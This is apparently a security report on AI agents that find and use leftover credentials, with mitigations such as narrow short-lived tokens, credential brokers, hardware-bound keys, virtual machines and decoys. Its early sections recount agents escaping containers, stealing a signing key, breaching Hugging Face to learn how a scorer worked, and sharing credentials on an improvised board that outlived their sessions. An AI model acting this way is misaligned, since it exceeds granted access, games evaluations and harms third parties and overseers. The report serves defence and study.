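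Encryption didn't protect the key, because the means to decrypt it was stored alongside it. Replacing the key after 13 July would have made the copy useless, but OpenAI had no reason to do so until it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI also points out that agents that can make new administrator tokens don't need to keep a hidden program running on the system. Removing an intruder's programs and accounts therefore doesn't end its access if the signing key is still valid.

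Agents also reached part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure that day and read 956 secrets from a secrets store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents were reading the secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

The leftover key may not account for all of this, because OpenAI's description does not make clear which evaluation run led to the cloud access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) places the discovery of the key in a separate run. The established result of finding the key is administrator access to Artifactory, which is serious because Artifactory supplies software to many other machines.

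On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in to its own systems, which helped the companies work out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Why agents are likely to find leftover secrets

In most of these cases, the agent couldn't finish its task with the access it had. Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't logged in to GitHub, Mythos Preview couldn't sign a code change, and the OpenAI agent in May was missing a file. These agents often kept looking when a person might have asked for help or given up, and a working credential was one of the most useful things they could find.

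A broken or impossible task can increase the risk to credentials elsewhere on the system, even if the task doesn't involve them. OpenAI's data on persistence supports this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board in Artifactory. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

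Agents also search places that people tend to ignore. Between them, they found credentials in program memory, an old public archive, a dataset and a software cache, so storing a secret somewhere obscure gives little protection.

The message board then let agents share what they found. METR counted about 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Setting up the board required only the permissions needed to install software. The agent that found the Hugging Face tokens on 10 July posted them straight away. An agent running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later used a credential from the board to read protected data.

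Sharing can also continue after an agent stops. One agent with little of its computing budget left sent its notes to a newly started agent with the same task. METR also found signs that a later group rediscovered the board after 13 July. Because agents can create leftover data as well as read it, a security team that ends a harmful run also needs to check what the agents wrote to shared storage.

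The risk grows with the number of agents, as it does with the number of copies. If 1,000 agents came across the same token and each had an independent 0.1% chance of using it, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one used it. If one agent posts the token to a shared board, the others no longer have to find it themselves.

Agents don't always use the credentials they find. METR describes an agent that found email credentials and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the other agents first, and ethical objections stopped the plan. Another agent kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's servers. METR found that such hesitation rarely limited what the agents did.

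During a 24-hour review before wider internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview refused to help steal model weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys, even under pressure. Other early versions later took credentials during ordinary work. A test that asks a model to commit an obvious theft may therefore miss the more common problem of an agent taking credentials to finish its task.

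### Test conditions, motives and undetected cases

OpenAI's agents ran without the safety filters, instructions and automatic reviews that the company uses in its products, because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

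That result is encouraging, but it concerns attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym, not the use of a token found during office work. Reduced safeguards also can't explain Anthropic's cases, many of which occurred while staff were using the models for ordinary tasks. Mythos Preview sometimes tried to get around obstacles even after the software running it had explicitly warned it not to.

METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. Much of the attack stemmed from their mistaken belief that the scorer would also check their methods. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

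METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

- 97 showed interest in the scorer.
- 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other attempts.
- 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

The categories overlap, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. About 60% of the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts, agents used credentials to try to pass the evaluation. METR's review ended at 13 July, so it doesn't explain why agents used the leftover signing key six days later.

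Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. It believes the incidents were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, with no hidden goal. The motive matters for judging the models, but it makes little difference to the owner of a stolen token. Defenders also can't rely on spotting hostile intent, because the agent may be doing the job they assigned.

None of these disclosures gives the rate at which agents use credentials they come across. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% is the closest, but it is a share of responses, and most responses probably involve no contact with a stray credential. The rate among agents that do find one could be far higher. The figure also depends on what the monitoring detected.

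Some cases will have gone undetected. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic's 24-hour review missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, partly because its automated tests couldn't easily imitate long sessions on networked computers. Most organisations that use AI agents probably monitor them less closely than either company does.

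To estimate how often its agents use credentials they were not given, a company could place harmless, marked credentials where the agents work, then count how many agents read them and how many try to use them.

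## Limiting the credentials an agent can reach

AI agents search so widely that a developer should expect them to find some leftover credentials, and removing every copy beforehand isn't realistic. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reports 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud, a credential-stealing worm. The secrets appeared in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. It is safer to give each credential little access and a short lifetime than to rely on finding every copy.

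### How lifetime affects the number of usable copies

A simple formula gives the average number of leaked copies that an attacker could use at any moment:

N = rate × validity

The rate is the number of copies that leak each day, and the validity is the number of days a copy keeps working after it leaks. The formula applies when copies outlast the credential. If a copy disappears before the credential expires, the copy's own lifetime replaces the validity.

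Suppose, for illustration, that ten copies leak each day, all of them from new credentials. With keys that last 90 days, N is 10 × 90, or about 900 usable copies at any time. With tokens that last an hour, N is 10 × 1/24, or about 0.4, and most of the time there is no usable copy. Halving the number of leaks would halve N, while switching from 90-day keys to one-hour tokens would divide it by 2,160.

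Many real credentials last much longer than 90 days. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If keys never expire and nobody revokes them, ten leaks a day add 3,650 usable copies every year.

Short credential lifetimes mainly protect against people and agents who find a copy later. The intruder who took BeyondTrust's session cookie used it within 30 minutes, so a one-hour limit might not have helped. An agent that reads another agent's output as it appears could use a leaked credential even sooner.

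### What tool servers use today

Agents often reach other services through MCP servers, programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53% of open-source MCP servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, which usually last a long time and rarely change. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which engineers sometimes print while debugging.

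These figures are approximate. Skverer's team collected the introductory documentation of 5,205 code repositories and had an AI model classify it. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. The model also couldn't identify the credential type in 26.4% of cases. Even so, static keys were clearly far more common than OAuth in late 2025.

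GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked. It partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put keys directly into those files.

### What each measure protects

A developer can limit the harm from leftover credentials in several ways, and each leaves some copies usable.

| Measure | Leftover copies it makes harmless | Leftover copies that remain a risk |
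|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Any copy that someone finds after it expires | Fresh copies, for the actions that the token allows |
| A separate identity for each agent and job | Copies from finished jobs, if the owner revokes the identity when the job ends | Copies from jobs that are still running |
| Credential broker | None directly, but it prevents most copies in the agent's memory, transcripts and prompts | Copies in the broker's own memory, dumps and logs, and stray credentials that the agent finds elsewhere |
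| Hardware-bound keys | Copies of tokens that work only with the key, once they leave the machine | Ordinary tokens, and any token that works for a while without the key |
| Separate virtual machines | None, but copies inside one machine are out of reach of agents in another | Copies in shared caches, logs and storage |
| Decoy credentials | None, though an attempt to use the decoy raises an alarm | All real credentials |

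*The comparison assumes that each measure works as its designers intended.*

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A narrow token allows only the actions that a task needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measures the effect of narrow tokens using a small service that issues tokens to agents and checks every request. When one agent hands part of its work to another, the service issues a new token that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent's program.

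In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker controlled the second agent. The attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulation when all agents shared one token, but an average of only 1.5 with narrow tokens. The gap depends on the size of the simulation, because a shared token allows every action in it by design. The more general result is that narrow tokens limited the second agent to its own task, however many other actions existed.

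The service also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a separate test, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity, and a dump of that program's memory might contain both. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles, and their results come from a minimal version they built for the study.

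Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out another weakness of narrow permissions. Someone has to predict what a model could do with a limited token, and that prediction may become wrong as models improve. Events at OpenAI on 26 June 2026 support this concern. Agents there had an ordinary Artifactory credential for installing software packages, and they used a flaw they found in how Artifactory renewed tokens to turn that credential into administrator access.

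Short token lifetimes can also interrupt long jobs. A training run that takes weeks may be unable to save its next checkpoint if its one-hour token isn't renewed. The program that supervises the job can renew the token in the background, well before it expires. For example, renewing one-hour tokens every 30 minutes lets jobs survive an outage of up to half an hour at the service that issues the tokens. Critical jobs may need longer-lived tokens to survive longer outages.

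The supervisor needs its own credential to request new tokens, and that credential has to last as long as the job. The agent shouldn't be able to reach it, because an intruder who finds it can keep requesting new tokens, and making the tokens short-lived then adds little protection. Renewal should also be automatic, because staff may abandon manual replacement, as Microsoft did with its consumer signing keys.

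### METR's stolen key

An attacker stole an API key from METR in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the key by asking an agent for it.

The stolen key was a live credential rather than a leftover copy, but the case shows how narrow access limits damage. METR distinguishes keys for public models from keys for unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials. METR and its security consultants concluded that the attacker had obtained only that key.

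The key's narrow access didn't limit how much the attacker could use it, though. Over three weeks, the attacker consumed credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR often runs large evaluations, so heavy use and error messages didn't seem unusual. Spending limits also weren't available for such a key at the time.

Shorter key lifetimes might not have stopped the theft, because the attacker had set up continuing access to the server and could perhaps have collected each new key. Monitoring would have had a better chance of stopping it early. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and monitors its keys for unusual use. It has also shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and reduced some permissions.

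Storing sensitive data separately protects it only if none of it ends up with the ordinary data. In May, a bug made some of METR's unpublished evaluation data accessible from the internet. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but it accidentally included some sensitive data. METR found no sign that attackers had read it.

### Separate identities for agents and jobs

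Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same Artifactory credential. When jobs share a credential, a copy left behind by one job works for as long as any other job needs it. The owner can't revoke the credential without interrupting all of them, and the access logs don't show which agent used it.

If each job has its own identity, the owner can revoke its access when the job ends, and any copies of its credentials left in old logs or memory stop working. The owner can also cut off one misbehaving agent while the others continue.

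On 5 and 6 July, after heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs. It also blocked the functions that agents had exploited and restricted the requests agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. On 9 July, agents also obtained anonymous Artifactory tokens valid for a year. Removing the shared credential was sensible, but it could achieve little while Artifactory still issued long-lived tokens to anyone who requested them.

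### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate service that holds credentials and makes authorised requests for an agent, which never sees them. A typical request works as follows:

1. The agent asks for an action, such as reading a file from a code repository, without supplying a credential.
2. The broker checks whether this agent may perform this action.
3. The broker adds the credential and sends the request to the service.
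4. The broker passes the result back to the agent, without the credential.

Anthropic uses this approach in Managed Agents, its service for running agents for customers. In an earlier design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. Now the tokens for external tools are in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy uses them to make requests. For code repositories, Anthropic sets up access when it creates the sandbox, so the agent doesn't handle the token. In copies of this second arrangement, the token could still end up in a settings file inside the sandbox, which is worth checking for.

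*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which the broker runs in a container next to each agent. An audit had found credentials in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. With the credentials in the broker, there is no reason to keep them in those files. The broker also limits how often an agent can make requests, where it can send them and how large they can be.

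A broker prevents many of the leftover copies described in earlier sections, because a token that never enters the agent's environment can't appear in the agent's transcript, in the model's input or in the accelerator memory that holds that input. Redaction is then needed mainly for credentials that the agent comes across in other people's files and logs.

### A test of a credential vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. An agent's code refers to a stored connection by name, and the broker adds the credential only to requests to that connection's service.

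On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments from inside the environment where agents' code runs. A request to GitHub that required a login succeeded, although the code that made it never held the credential. The researchers looked for credentials in environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the version of the request visible to the program, and found none. They also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, as well as unrelated services that require a login, and none of these received the credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

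Another connection, to a source of economic data, failed because its settings put the key in a part of the request where the provider didn't look for it. The failed request didn't expose the key, and the researchers didn't count the request among the 16 checks.

The basic separation worked under the conditions tested, but the results don't establish how it would hold up against a determined attacker. The researchers didn't test what happens when an approved service redirects a request elsewhere or is controlled by an attacker. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts credentials or whether it fully deletes them, which matters because the vault can leave copies too.

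### Misuse and concentration of risk

An agent that can't see a credential can still misuse the access the broker gives it. If the broker will delete files on request, a confused or manipulated agent can have it delete the wrong ones. Kenney and colleagues rated several threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding a vault. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but the difference makes sense because a vault hides a credential without reducing its permissions.

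The broker therefore has to check each action as well as hide the credential. It can let an agent read one repository but not publish to it, and ask a person for approval before the agent deletes data or sends money. These checks should run outside the model, so that an attacker who manipulates the model can't switch them off.

A broker also concentrates risk, because someone who breaks into it may get every credential it holds. LiteLLM, a popular gateway through which programs send requests to AI models, is one example of such software being compromised. Two compromised versions of its Python package were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM believes the compromise came from Trivy, a security scanner in its own build process. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image weren't affected, because its components were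 pinned to specific versions.

Keeping many credentials in one broker is a legitimate concern, as the July break-in to OpenAI's secrets store shows. But without a broker, the credentials would be spread across the machines where agents run code. A broker has a much narrower job than those machines and doesn't need to run model-written code, so it should be easier to protect. Operators can turn off its memory dumps. They can also give each team its own broker, so that one break-in doesn't expose every team's credentials.

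### Hardware-bound keys

A hardware-bound key is a cryptographic key that a secure chip creates and never releases. Programs can have the chip sign data with the key but can't copy it, so the key itself can't end up in a log or a memory dump.

Google has begun to use such keys to protect browser sessions. In April, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that the feature was available in Chrome on Windows. A website issues short-lived session cookies, and Chrome must prove that it still has the key before it gets a new one. A thief can copy the current cookie but can't renew it. Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" in its own early use but gives no figure.

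Short-lived cookies would limit the danger from old HAR files, the browser recordings that exposed Okta's customers. A thief could still use a stolen cookie until it expired, and malicious software that stays on the user's computer could take new cookies as they arrive.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes something similar for agents. The design borrows from passkeys, which replace passwords with keys on a person's device. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys on their own because a person has to approve each login with a gesture such as a fingerprint. Ganesan cites Skverer's figures on static keys as evidence that agents need an alternative.

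In this design, a separate program called the authenticator controls the keys, with a different key for each agent and service. A person first signs a mandate, which lists the services and actions that the agent may use and when the permission ends. After that, a request works as follows:

1. The software that runs the agent identifies the service from the live network connection. The model can't choose a different one.
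2. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. For high-risk actions, it asks a person for approval, possibly on their phone.
3. The chip signs the request.
4. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

A leftover copy of such a token would be useless on another machine even before it expired. But some older services accept only ordinary tokens. For those services, the authenticator would act as a broker and keep the token away from the model, but a copy that leaked from the authenticator would still work.

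Ganesan hasn't built the full system and reports no measurements. He considers how the design would have affected five real incidents, and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. One was a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan concludes that with this design, the packages would have found no credentials on disk. This is plausible only if developers had moved all their credentials to the new system, which would take cooperation from many services.

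Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature, so malware on the same machine might be able to request one. People may also approve requests without reading them carefully, especially if they receive many.

### Separate virtual machines and narrower networks

Many agents run in containers, which separate programs from one another but share the host machine's kernel. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself give an agent control of the host.

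The next day, OpenAI required all jobs on the affected research platform to run in small virtual machines. It initially blocked all their outgoing connections. It also cut off their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the platform. Under its longer-term plan, high-risk jobs will have two independent layers of network controls and no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a restricted service that supplies cached pages.

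The network changes matter as much as the virtual machines. On 9 July, an agent had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet. The agent reached the internet through Artifactory, which was allowed to make outside connections. Separate virtual machines also wouldn't have hidden the leftover signing key, which was in a shared cache.

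### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that grants no access and raises an alarm when someone tries it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on AI agents that were trying to export records from a mock service. In the first trials, the service had a debugging page that exposed the real key, and the decoys were elsewhere. The agent ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

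Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been. The main experiment used a small model with 4 billion parameters and compared three setups, with 20 sessions each:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

*Results from Ghifiardi's main experiment.*

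Removing the real key stopped the theft by itself. Adding the decoy prevented nothing more, but it let the system identify the attacking agent and block it. In a separate test, an alarm from a decoy login service led the system to block an attacker within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker had a valid token. A legitimate program using the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy anyway and lost its access. Ghifiardi treats this as a false alarm and recommends temporary blocks, such as the 15-minute ones in the study. A developer who wants to know whether agents use credentials they weren't given might find the alarm useful.

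The study used small models and one artificial service, and more capable agents may be better at recognising decoys. Placement probably matters with any model, because an agent that has already found what it needs has no reason to keep looking. Debugging pages, old logs and shared caches are good places for decoys. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but doesn't describe them.

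### Cleaning up after an intrusion

After an intrusion, the owner needs to replace the exposed keys and clear the places where copies may remain. Doing only one can leave intruders a way back in. The Artifactory signing key that agents stole on 13 July had also reached an outside website, so clearing OpenAI's cache would still have left the key usable. Replacing only the key would have left the agents' code for making tokens in the cache, and perhaps other credentials that nobody had thought to replace.

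The owner should close the route that the intruder used before issuing new keys, or the intruder can take those too. Closing one route may not be enough. In early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, but a week later agents used another flaw to steal a signing key from the rebuilt system. An owner should be able to replace keys quickly and repeatedly, without stopping every job. The owner should also replace credentials that seem unused, like the four that Cloudflare missed after the Okta breach.

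From 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. A full rebuild is expensive, but it doesn't require finding every copy. The owner must still make sure that backups don't restore the old files.

Investigators also need to preserve evidence, which may contain the same credentials. After a key theft, METR made a full copy of the compromised server and replaced all the server's credentials. Investigators can still use the copy, but the credentials in it no longer work.
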